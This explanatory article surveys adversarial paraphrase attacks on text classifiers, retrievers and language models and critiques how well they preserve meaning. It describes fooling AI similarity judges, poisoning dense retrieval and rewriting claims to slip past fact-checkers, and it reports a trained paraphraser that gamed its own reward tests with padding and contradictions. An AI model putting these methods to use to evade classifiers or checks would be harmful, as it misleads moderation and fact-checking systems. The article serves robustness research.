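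Dividing the margin by √Σ gives Z, the smallest budget that makes a flip possible. With a margin of 0.3, Z is 0.075 for the first-axis classifier and 0.3 for the second-axis one, corresponding to cosines of 0.997 and 0.955. A cosine threshold of 0.99 would protect the second-axis classifier but not the first-axis one.

### Equal models and blind spots

If A equals B, the ratio is 1 in every direction, so every small change moves the target's embedding exactly as far as the proxy's. The two encoders are then locally isometric, and the attacker has no difference between them to exploit. (The isometry losses described earlier compare embeddings before and after an edit, whereas this condition compares two models' responses to the same edit.) The label of a text with a margin below η can still flip, and both models' embeddings may misrepresent the meaning in the same way.

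The index also depends on the scale of the target's embeddings. Doubling all of them quadruples λ* and doubles the margins, so Z stays the same. Z is therefore better for comparing target models.

At the other extreme, the proxy may not respond at all to a change that moves the target. With B = diag(0, 1), change 1 has no effect on the proxy, so the ratio has no upper limit. For example, an encoder that converts its input to lower case gives "Polish" and "polish" the same embedding. That edit would pass even a cosine threshold of 1, although a target that distinguishes capitals might respond to it.

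Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest removing such directions or adding a small constant ν to the diagonal of B. The constant makes the index finite but can also determine how large the index is. With B = diag(0, 1), the index is 8,000 for ν = 0.0005 and 80,000 for ν = 0.00005. In their own experiments, the results stayed stable when they made ν ten times larger or smaller.

### How far the approximation reaches

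The Jacobians approximate each embedding's curved path with a straight line. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the resulting error in the target's predicted movement is at most Cη²/(2β), where C limits how sharply the target's embedding curves and β is the smallest eigenvalue of B. In the worked example β is 0.25, so if C were 2, the error would be at most 0.04. For the first-axis classifier, a flip would then be certain with a margin below 0.36 and impossible with one above 0.44. Between those values, the approximation doesn't determine whether a flip is possible. The linear estimate of distance in the proxy's embedding has a similar error.

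The error grows fastest where the similarity model responds weakly. If that model became ten times less sensitive to the change that affects it least, the predicted movement of the target model would grow at most tenfold, but the upper bound on the error would grow a hundredfold. Very high values of the index are therefore the least reliable.

### From directions to real paraphrases

A real attack tests a finite list of paraphrases. One that flips the label while staying within the budget proves that such a flip exists, but if the search fails, a paraphrase outside the list might still work.

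We could conclude more from a failed search only if the list of candidates were very dense. If every change allowed by a slightly smaller budget, η − δ, lies within δ of some candidate, the best candidate achieves at least (η − 2δ)√Σ. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 80% of the worst case, or 0.32 instead of 0.4 for the first-axis classifier. But the number of candidates needed grows roughly as (η/δ)^q, where q is the number of basic changes. That is about 100 candidates for two basic changes and 10³² for 32.

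An attacker who knows the classifier can avoid this by searching only along the direction that changes the score fastest, where a few evenly spaced points are enough. But there may be no real paraphrase in that direction.

If a search finds no flips in 100 randomly drawn texts, the tester can be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on fewer than 3% of such texts, though a different search might succeed much more often.

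### The attack that prompted the analysis

The analysis developed from an attack on two financial sentiment classifiers, FinBERT and FinGPT. Can Türetken (2024) first presented the attack in a master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) then reported in *Battle of Transformers* that it changed a substantial proportion of both models' predictions on three public datasets. A journal version followed in 2026.

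The attack has OpenAI's GPT-4o write 25 paraphrases of each sentence, as tommijohnsen explains in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, an article about the journal version. It ranks them by

(similarity to the original under GPT-4o) / (similarity to the original under the target)

GPT-4o then checks whether the top three paraphrases keep the sentiment. In one example, "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" became "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". The paraphrase omits the percentage, but a reader can work it out from the two amounts. The classifier labelled the original positive and the paraphrase neutral.

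On the Financial PhraseBank, a set of labelled sentences from financial news, the attack cut FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. FinBERT had been trained on this dataset. The attack also changed 54% of FinBERT's predictions on a dataset of tweets and 50% on another dataset of news. Many predictions flipped because of a single word. FinBERT labelled a sentence positive when a company's loss "narrowed" but negative when the loss "fell", although both are good news.

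The attack's similarity ratio resembles the ratio in the theory, but the two can favor different paraphrases. Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity to the original of 0.95 under GPT-4o and 0.60 under the target, and a second has 0.80 and 0.50. The attack divides GPT-4o's similarity by the target's, which gives 1.58 and 1.60, so it prefers the second paraphrase even though GPT-4o's embedding moves twice as far. The theory's ratio is the target's squared distance divided by GPT-4o's. For embeddings of length 1, this is 8 for the first paraphrase and 2.5 for the second. The attack therefore rewards disagreement between the models without setting a fixed limit on how far GPT-4o's embedding can move.

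It therefore relies on GPT-4o's final check to reject bad paraphrases. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, and its check covers sentiment, not the full meaning. The attack needs the target's embeddings to compute its ratio, so Leippold and Can Turetken describe it as white-box (the attacker has access to the model's internals), although tommijohnsen calls it black-box.

### Testing the theory on FinBERT

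Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their predictions on 190 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank that FinBERT classified correctly and that all the annotators had labelled the same way. The proxy was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a Sentence-BERT model. FinBERT has three labels, so they measured the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

The basic changes come in two versions. The soft-token version adjusts token probabilities in 32 random directions, on the same principle as GBDA. The paraphrase version uses the attack on financial classifiers to write real paraphrases of 185 sentences, typically 35 per sentence, and treats the step from the original to each paraphrase as one basic change.

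The worst direction for the embedding was usually far from the worst direction for the classifier. The median of λ*/Σ was about 110 with soft tokens and 30 with paraphrases, so the embedding could move roughly 11 and 5 times as far overall, respectively, as in the direction that changes the label. A safety guarantee based on λ* is therefore much too cautious for FinBERT and rules out almost nothing unless the budget is very small.

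The linear prediction matched the soft-token model's actual movement up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the actual movement fell increasingly short of the prediction. Every paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original on the paper's budget scale, roughly eight times as far. The test also started from a blend that gave each original token a weight of only 0.42, because the approximation broke down too soon with nearly pure tokens. The range in which the prediction is accurate may therefore contain no real paraphrases.

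The linear theory, applied to the paraphrases, predicted that 97% of sentences could flip at the largest budgets. In actual tests, 11% of sentences flipped with four paraphrases each, 31% with 25, and 39% with all of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute the gap to the small number of candidates and to the linear model, which tends to overestimate movement.

The linear model also allows combinations of steps that may not match any text, so an attacker may have nothing to submit to the classifier. For example, if two paraphrases move the proxy in almost the same direction but the target in different directions, subtracting one step from the other uses little of the budget and moves the target a long way.

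Z was better at ranking sentences than at predicting an exact budget. Its rank correlation with the distance to the nearest label-flipping paraphrase was 0.58. Its AUC for predicting a flip within the median budget was 0.91, meaning that Z ranked a random sentence that flipped as more vulnerable than a random one that did not 91% of the time. A tester could use this ranking to decide which sentences to examine first.

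These figures probably overstate how well Z predicts flips, because Z was calculated from the same paraphrases used to test it. The overlap also explains why Z was never higher than the real distance. If a paraphrase at distance d flips the label, the linear model includes that exact step, so Z can hardly exceed d. It would be fairer to calculate Z from half of the paraphrases and predict flips among the other half. The correlation also covers 184 sentences that supposedly all had a flip, which is hard to reconcile with a search that flipped 39%, unless the two counts use different budgets or definitions of a flip.

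### Attacks on the similarity model itself

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call a successful attack unambiguous evidence of vulnerability. That holds if the proxy reflects meaning accurately. When an edit barely moves the proxy but moves the target a long way, the target may be too sensitive to a harmless edit, or the edit may have changed the meaning without moving the proxy much. The index is high in both cases, since neither A nor B measures meaning.

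*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. A first-order example keeps the meaning of the text and fools the target model. A second-order example fools the similarity model, whatever the target does. In one example, the task was to decide whether a statement follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side." The edit changed the statement from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the USE embeddings of the two statements had a cosine similarity of 0.93. The target correctly switched from "entailment" to "contradiction", but a standard attack would count the switch as an error.

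Morris searched for such cases by attacking the similarity models with antonyms. The attack had to replace at least three words with antonyms from WordNet while keeping the similarity score above a threshold. A language model also rejected replacements that were too improbable in context. In a film review, the attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the USE cosine was still 0.92. A synonym attack on the same review scored 0.96, so both would have passed a threshold of 0.9.

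Morris then compared USE with BERTScore as constraints. At each threshold, he measured how often a synonym attack fooled a classifier and how often the antonym attack fooled the similarity model. He combined the results into a score called ACCS, which is high when some threshold blocks most antonym edits but allows most synonym edits. He also ran three ordinary tests on fixed pairs of texts and scored them by AUC. The table gives the ACCS results for attacks on BERT.

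| Test | Score | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of real questions from Quora | AUC | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, pairs that share most of their words | AUC | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Sentences edited with synonyms or antonyms | AUC | 0.635 | 0.710 |
| Attacks on SNLI sentence pairs | ACCS | 0.730 | 0.590 |
| Attacks on SST-2 film reviews | ACCS | 0.423 | 0.290 |
| Attacks on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | ACCS | 0.383 | 0.382 |

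USE had a higher ACCS than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and target model, though one was practically a tie. Morris concludes that USE is an effective constraint and that BERTScore is nearly useless. Yet BERTScore did better on two of the three fixed tests, including the one built to resemble an attack. He attributes this to BERTScore being better at detecting changes of one or two words and USE at detecting larger ones. The antonym attack always changed at least three words, so the comparison may have favoured USE. An attack that changes only one word could reverse the ranking.

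First-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones, so Morris suggests that most examples in ordinary attacks are real errors by the target model. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two counts come from different attacks, and it is much harder to find three words with suitable antonyms than a few with synonyms. Measuring what share of an ordinary attack's successes are second-order requires checking the meaning of the edited texts.

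### Different words, nearly the same embedding

An attacker with access to an encoder's internals can make much larger changes to a text than swapping antonyms. Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, replaced most of a document's wording while keeping its embedding close to the original. They attacked search systems that embed queries and documents and rank the documents by similarity. The loss of meaning is deliberate, because the attacker wants to add useless documents whose embeddings resemble those of useful ones.

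The method uses two networks. A reconstruction model learns to turn an encoder's token embeddings back into text, and it recovered about 99% of tokens correctly. A small perturbation model, trained afresh for each document, then alters the embeddings to minimise

L = L_MSE − min(L_CE, 5)

L_MSE is the average squared change in the embeddings, so minimising it keeps them near the original. L_CE is the cross-entropy between the original tokens and the reconstructed ones, which grows as the original tokens become less probable. L_CE has a minus sign in the loss, so training rewards different wording. It is capped at 5, so the reward stops growing once the original tokens have a typical probability of about 0.7%. Training was unstable without the cap.

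Against the encoder SimLM, the new method's document reached the top ten results for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the dataset. HotFlip, an older attack that replaces one token at a time, reached the top ten for 45% to 77%, but its text was much less fluent. On one dataset, the average perplexity was 6,033 for HotFlip and 189 for the new method, so a filter for improbable wording would be less likely to catch the new method's documents.

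Three specialists in information retrieval read 30 of the documents and found that 93% did not express the same information as the original. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figure was 83%. Li and Lupart report search rankings instead of cosines, so we can't tell which similarity threshold the documents would pass. Their results show that a text can stay close enough to an embedding to rank highly in a search and still lose the message.

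An ordinary word-replacement attack is less likely to produce such text, because it picks words from candidate lists and only checks the proxy's score. The risk is greater for attacks that include a similarity score in their objective, such as GBDA and TransFool, because the optimiser can directly exploit errors in that score.

When Li and Lupart fine-tuned the encoder SimLM with 7,000 such documents as examples of irrelevant text, the attack's success rate fell by an average of only 7.9% relative to its earlier level.

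## How is meaning held when whole sentences are rewritten?

A faithful rewording may share almost no words with the original. In *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an automated search turned the exam question "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" into "Which ancient plant is recognized as the primary ancestor of modern corn?" Both questions have the same answer, but they share only the words "is", "the" and "of".

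Limits designed for word replacement work badly for such rewrites. A cap on the share of changed words rejects them, and a similarity score can rank a change of meaning above a faithful rewording. In the simplified encoder used earlier, which averages unrelated word vectors, two texts of n and m words that share s words have a cosine of s/√(nm). For the two maize questions this is 3/√(7 × 12), or 0.33. Liang and colleagues also compare "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" with the same question about 24 = 3p. The answers differ, but the questions share nine of their ten words and symbols, so their cosine is 0.90, and any threshold that accepted the maize rewording would also accept the altered equation.

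Real encoders recognise synonyms, so the gap is smaller in practice, but whole-sentence rewrites still score low. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, tested two older paraphrasing attacks on news items and measured average USE cosines of 0.58 and 0.51, while TextFooler's check corresponds to a minimum of 0.878. Some of those paraphrases had surely lost the meaning, but a threshold that high would also reject many good rewrites.

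### Searching among sentence vectors

One alternative is to search for paraphrases in the latent space of a text autoencoder. The encoder turns a sentence into a vector in this space, and the decoder turns a vector back into a sentence. If the autoencoder has learned to place paraphrases near one another, a small change to a sentence's vector may reword the whole sentence and keep its meaning.

Moraffah and Liu's attack, S2B2, uses an autoencoder built from BERT and GPT-2. It adds random shifts to the sentence's vector, decodes the results and tries them on the target model. It then moves the average shift towards those that did best, which requires the target's label probabilities but no gradients. The attack draws 20 shifts in each of 50 rounds, or up to 1,000 queries per text, and minimises

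max(0, log p_y − max_{k≠y} log p_k) + λ(1 − R)

where p_k is the target's probability for label k, y is the correct label, and R is the recall part of BERTScore. The penalty has the same form as GBDA's but is much weaker: Moraffah and Liu found that weights of 0.5 and 1 worked best, against at least 20 in GBDA. Suppose a classifier with two labels is 99% sure of the correct one. Changing its answer lowers the first term by log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. With λ = 1, losing all similarity adds only 1, so the attack can profit from discarding the meaning altogether.

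Against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers, S2B2 succeeded on 81% to 84% of news items, 62% to 65% of film reviews and 64% to 67% of business reviews. The average USE cosines were about 0.71, 0.66 and 0.72. There is reason to doubt these raw success rates. When Moraffah and Liu perturbed the vectors of news items without any search, BERT still misclassified 69% of the rewrites. A BERT news classifier got 95% of ordinary items right in the tests of GBDA, so it seems unlikely to misclassify 69% of faithful paraphrases. Many of the decoded texts were probably about something else.

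Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, combined a similar search with a separate final check. They attacked models that take an image and a request, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and mark the matching pixels. A model's score is the overlap between the marked area and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. SPARTA tries to lower this score by rewording the request.

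It works in the latent space of SONAR, an autoencoder that represents each sentence by 768 numbers:

1. Encode the request as a vector z₀ and start a normal distribution with its centre μ at z₀.
2. Draw 32 vectors from the distribution, decode them into requests and run the target on each.
3. Use reinforcement learning to shift the distribution towards vectors that lowered the overlap, with a penalty of 50,000 × ‖μ − z₀‖².
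4. Decode the new centre, save the resulting request and repeat, for 100 rounds.

Moving the centre by 0.001 adds 0.05 to the penalty, and moving it by 0.01 adds 5. The penalty therefore keeps the centre close to z₀, but closeness in SONAR's space is only a rough measure of similarity in meaning. One of the 768 numbers has a correlation of −0.96 with the length of the text, so the penalty also discourages rewrites that are merely longer or shorter. The decoder also makes errors. When Zinkovich and colleagues decoded unchanged vectors, the sentences had a BLEU score of only 0.72 against the originals.

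Keeping the meaning therefore depends largely on the final check, which accepts a request only if an AI judge gives it 5 out of 5, its capitals and final punctuation match the original's, and its cosine under the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B is at least 0.825. The cosine threshold is meant to catch riddles that the judge let through. For example, a rival attack had replaced "the sauce" with "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish", followed by a vague description of something fluid.

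Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs themselves to test the check. When the judge was used alone, 53% of the rewrites it accepted were valid. Adding the punctuation and cosine filters raised this to 67%, but lowered the share of valid rewrites that passed from 95% to 85%. The error rate on SPARTA's own output may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many long paraphrases, but it may also be higher, because they tuned the cosine threshold on the same pairs.

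SPARTA found an accepted rewrite that cut the overlap by at least 10% for 23% to 45% of requests, depending on the target and dataset. GBDA, which can only replace tokens, did so for 2% to 14%. A language model that revised its paraphrase ten times in response to the scores succeeded for 14% to 32%, and beat SPARTA on one of the six targets on one dataset. SPARTA's advantage may come partly from being allowed 3,200 runs of the target per request.

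### Training a paraphraser on an all-or-nothing reward

Instead of searching afresh for every text, an attacker can train a paraphraser to produce adversarial examples directly. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, did this with T5, a model that turns one text into another. The reward for turning x into x′ is

r = max(0, min(α, η δ V))

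V is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, η scales it and α caps it. The factor δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes all of the following tests, and 0 otherwise:

- An entailment model gives a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The cosine between their Sentence-BERT embeddings is at least 0.8.
- A language model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the paraphrase is an acceptable sentence.
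- The two lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase does not begin or end with an added contrast phrase, such as "however" or "nonetheless".

Because the reward is multiplied by δ, a paraphrase that fails a test gets no reward, however much it lowers the target's confidence. With η = 1 and a high cap, a paraphrase that lowers that confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 gets a reward of 0.7 at a cosine similarity of 0.81 or 0.99, but 0 at 0.79. The reward therefore doesn't favor paraphrases that are closer to the original once they pass the threshold.

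A zero reward gives little guidance, because a near miss and gibberish both receive it. Roth and colleagues make the reward r more informative by subtracting a baseline b, the average reward of 48 paraphrases of the same text. Training then makes a paraphrase more likely if r − b is positive and less likely if it is negative. If b is 0.3, a paraphrase that fails a test gets −0.3, so the model learns to avoid it, while one with a reward of 0.7 gets +0.4. But if all 48 paraphrases receive zero, b is also 0 and the model learns nothing from another failure. The method therefore needs a paraphraser that sometimes succeeds before training. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from the original paraphraser, which helps keep its output readable.

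The untrained paraphraser succeeded on 14.5% of short film reviews and 11.3% of financial news sentences when it wrote 48 versions of each with beam search, a method that keeps the most probable wordings. After training, the best runs reached 85.5% and 88.1% according to the paper's tables, but 61.9% and 82.0% according to its running text. Under the same tests, TextFooler reached 67.7% and 50.9% with slightly more queries. The 48 queries per text exclude those used in training, so the method is worthwhile only for an attacker with many texts to edit.

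Training also rewards the paraphraser for finding flaws in the tests. Early versions wrote very short sentences, or softened a review by framing it with "although" and "nonetheless", so Roth and colleagues added the last two tests to stop this. During training, the paraphraser also repeated telephone numbers, added a string of "and"s to reach the maximum length, and wrote plain contradictions. One successful attack on a classifier of questions changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" This turned a question about a place into one about how to get there. The classifier labeled the new question as asking about an abbreviation, which is wrong for both versions.

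In a small human check on the financial sentences, 59% of the trained model's adversarial examples kept the correct label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-replacement attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Multiplying these shares by the success rates in the tables gives rough valid success rates of 52%, 46% and 11%, respectively. Training still helped a great deal, but about two-fifths of the trained model's apparent successes were not errors by the target model.

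### One language model proposes and another checks

SECA, the attack by Liang and colleagues, replaces the similarity threshold with an AI judge. It attacks multiple-choice questions and solves

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to J(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

Here x₀ is the original question, and P(y* | x) is the target's probability of answering with a chosen wrong option y*, usually a single letter. X is the set of questions that a language model called the proposer can write. J is 1 only if the judge finds that all five conditions hold:

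- Each question entails the other.
- The new question adds no information beyond the original and the answer options.
- It omits nothing essential.
- It keeps the original meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

The judge receives the correct answer to the original question, which makes the last condition easier to apply. The attack does not test coherence separately during the search, because Liang and colleagues assume that the proposer's output is coherent. They measure perplexity under GPT-2 afterwards and count only the amount above 60 as an error.

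The search starts with three copies of the original question and repeats these steps for up to 30 rounds:

1. Ask the proposer, GPT-4.1-nano, for three rewordings of each of the three current questions, with randomly varied instructions so that the rewordings differ.
2. Keep those that give the wrong option a higher probability than the best question so far.
3. Ask the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each of these with the original, and discard any that fail.
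4. Carry the three most effective questions into the next round.

This order saves money because the more expensive judge is used only on rewordings that would improve the attack. A full search tries at most 270 rewordings and takes about two minutes. Comparing each rewording with the original, instead of with the previous version, limits the gradual drift in meaning that TextAttack's version of TextFooler allows. Some drift still occurs. Partway through the maize search, "ancient" replaced "wild", although an ancient plant need not be wild.

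Liang and colleagues used 347 questions from 16 subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, after removing any for which a target did not favour the correct answer. An attack succeeded if the target chose a wrong option and a second AI judge found the target's explanation false or unfaithful to the question. Because the targets answered with some randomness, the table gives both the success rate for a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in 30. All figures are percentages averaged over the 16 subjects, and those for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 come from about 100 questions.

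| Target | Original, 30 attempts | SECA, 30 attempts | Original, one attempt | SECA, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 47 | 81 | 4 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56 | 83 | 7 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11 | 47 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 33 | 0 | 17 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2 | 28 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 28 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5 | 35 | 1 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23 | 66 | 4 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 34 | 1 | 29 |

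The 30-attempt figures need to be compared with results on the original wording, because Llama-3-8B failed at least once on over half of the original questions simply by having 30 chances. The effect is clearer in the single-attempt figures, where GPT-4o-mini almost never failed on the original questions but failed on 18% of the reworded ones. The questions on which the attack succeeded tended to be longer and to use more varied vocabulary.

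None of these targets reasons before answering, and the prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so each model has to commit to a letter before explaining it. The results therefore say little about current models that work through a problem first. (Sharma and colleagues later adapted SECA to newer models.)

Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for SECA, but the same judge both filtered the rewordings and measured the error, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed. Two human annotators provide a better test. The judge accepted every rewording that they accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the rewordings the judge had accepted, and the other rejected 32%. If annotators rejected successful attacks at the same rates, the 28% success rate against GPT-4o-mini would fall to about 20%. The true figure could be lower still, since a rewording that changes the question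 is more likely to change the answer.

### Steering similarity during the rewrite

The attacks above score a rewrite only when it is complete. In *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *Adaptive Greedy Local Search* (AGLS), which tracks similarity while it edits. The attack splits a text into clauses, hides the verbs and plural nouns, and has BERT rank possible replacements. At the end of each clause, it compares the text so far with the same part of the original. If similarity is below a threshold, the attack picks replacements that BERT ranks higher, and if similarity is above it, the attack picks less likely ones.

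AGLS thus treats the threshold as a target. Whenever an edit is closer to the original than the threshold requires, AGLS moves further away. The threshold is a BERTScore of 0.80, although the description of the method refers to the cosine between BERT embeddings. Unless the scores were rescaled, 0.80 is lenient for BERTScore.

AGLS still replaces single words, so it is closer to TextFooler than to SECA. In one arithmetic problem, it changed "runs a bubble bath" to "prepares a bubble bath" and "14 single rooms" to "14 single accommodations", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it succeeded on 91% of those GPT-4 had answered correctly and 68% of those GPT-4o had. On SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 37% and 20%. Across nine targets and four datasets, success rates ranged from 1% to 91%.

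The highest figures deserve little weight. GPT-4 solved only 27.5% of the original GSM8K problems, because the prompt told it to give the number without intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues state that they used 1,000 questions per dataset, yet every GSM8K accuracy in their main results is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 questions. If there were 40, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 11 to one. The experiment also did not test whether harmless rewording changed the answers, as it may when a model is guessing at sums.

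### Rewriting with only the target's answers as feedback

Many deployed systems return only a label, without probabilities. Sultana and colleagues designed two attacks for this setting. Both target language models that classify texts from a prompt alone. In the more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the target chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original. The rewrite must score at least 6 when Llama-3-70B is the judge and at least 7 when GPT-4o is. If it fails, the models try again, for up to eight rounds of feedback.

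With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 47% and 52% of texts in two spam datasets, 65% of false political statements, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive messages. With Llama-3-70B in both roles, its success rates ranged from 61% to 100%. Static Deceptor, which gives one model fixed instructions, usually succeeded less often, but with GPT-4o it cost $0.015 per text, compared with $0.07 for Dynamic Deceptor.

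A score from a language model can look more precise than it is. Llama-3-70B scored every pair 1, 2, or at least 6, so thresholds of 3 and 6 would have accepted the same rewrites. It also gave high scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that hateful messages had become less aggressive, spam had often lost its links and telephone numbers, and some false statements had turned into fictional scenarios. A spammer could put the link back, but a classifier that lets through a message that is no longer hateful has not made an error, so the 97% is probably much too high.

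Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked fact-checking systems that search for evidence, compare it with a claim and classify the claim as true or false. They allowed only ten queries per text. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the first one's instructions after each failure. A rewrite counts only if it meets a similarity threshold, passes a separate yes-or-no test of whether it keeps the core assertion, and is coherent.

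The attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against modern systems based on language models. Word- and character-level attacks reached at most 3.9%, but they need probabilities that the targets do not provide, so they had to be developed on a substitute model. An older system that found evidence by matching words failed on 97% of claims, as one would expect if a rewording that shares few words with the original no longer retrieves the evidence.

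The test of the core assertion is a useful addition because it addresses what a fact-checker has to judge. Hedging is a difficult case for it because a hedge can change the claim. "Reports suggest that the mayor took bribes" can be true when "The mayor took bribes" is false. Hedges evidently helped some rewrites, since Bethany and colleagues cut the attack's success by up to 65% with a defence that simplifies complex sentences and removes hedges.

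### What holds the meaning, and what it costs

The success rates in the table use different tasks and definitions of success, so they cannot rank the attacks.

| Attack | Test of meaning | Targets | Success rate | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2 (Moraffah and Liu) | BERTScore penalty, no minimum | BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers | 62–84% | Up to 1,000 queries |
| SPARTA (Zinkovich and colleagues) | Distance penalty; then AI judge and cosine of at least 0.825 | Image-marking models | 23–45% | 3,200 queries |
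| Trained paraphraser (Roth and colleagues) | Five tests, including a cosine of at least 0.8 | Sentiment classifiers | 86–88% | 48 queries, plus training |
| SECA (Liang and colleagues) | AI judge with five conditions | Nine language models | 28–83% in 30 attempts | Up to 270 rewordings |
| AGLS (Zhang and colleagues) | BERTScore held near 0.80 | Nine language models | 1–91% | Up to 2.5 seconds |
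| Dynamic Deceptor (Sultana and colleagues) | AI similarity score of at least 6 or 7 | GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B | 47–100% | Up to eight rounds of feedback |
| Two-agent rewriting (Bethany and colleagues) | Similarity threshold and core-assertion test | Modern fact-checking systems | 20–40% | Up to 10 queries |

S2B2's soft constraint does not guarantee that an individual text keeps its meaning. The attacks with hard constraints guarantee that the final text passed a test, but the test is only as reliable as the model that applied it. When people checked the texts accepted by SPARTA, SECA and the trained paraphraser, they found that between about a quarter and two-fifths were invalid in each case.

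Whether an attack can exploit a test's weaknesses also depends on how it uses the test. Roth and colleagues train the paraphraser directly against the tests, so it can learn the tests' weaknesses and exploit them on every text. SECA only selects among rewordings from a model without such training. SPARTA's search never receives the judge's verdicts, so it cannot adapt to them.

Even without training, a long search gives a flawed judge more chances to err. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of the rewrites that change the meaning, and its errors are independent. If it sees ten such rewrites, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and if it sees 100, the chance is 99.4%. The attack then selects the accepted rewrite that does the most damage to the target's answer, which is often one that changes the meaning. A small query budget like the one Bethany and colleagues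 used therefore limits false successes as well as cost.

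## Do human readers agree that the meaning was kept?

Several groups of researchers have asked people to read TextFooler's edits, but they tested for meaning in different ways. In one survey, readers gave 86% of the edited reviews the correct label, positive or negative. Another group estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks keep the meaning, counting only texts in which every replacement word is acceptable. Both figures can be true because a review can still sound positive or negative when some of its replacement words are unacceptable.

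### Rating the change in meaning

Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack that searches with a genetic algorithm. TextFooler attacked BERT classifiers of film and business reviews. For each attack and dataset, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 100 successful edits. Ten workers saw each edit next to the original, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

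Researchers in earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were. This wording matters because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 ("Agree") from human readers. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. One TextFooler edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

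The workers often disagreed. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most common answer, compared with about 3.8 if they had picked at random among the five answers. The results are also averages, so we can't tell from them what share of the edits reached 4.

The edits also damaged the grammar. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". One of the checker's rules, which flags wrong verb forms after words like "can't", found 25 errors in the originals and 328 in the edited texts.

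In a separate test, workers read single sentences from film reviews and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They mistook altered sentences for real ones in 430 of 1,000 judgements, and real sentences for altered ones in 186 of 1,000. Their accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Stricter thresholds and TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would satisfy readers. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine of 0.9 between word vectors. TextAttack's version of TextFooler requires only 0.5. Keeping the word threshold at 0.9, they generated edits at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 edits per threshold. They chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning.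 This threshold applies to a BERT encoder trained to measure similarity, so it can't be applied directly to USE.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search but applies both thresholds and rejects edits in which LanguageTool finds new errors. The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers.

| Task | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Raw success, TextFooler | Raw success, TFAdjusted |
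|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
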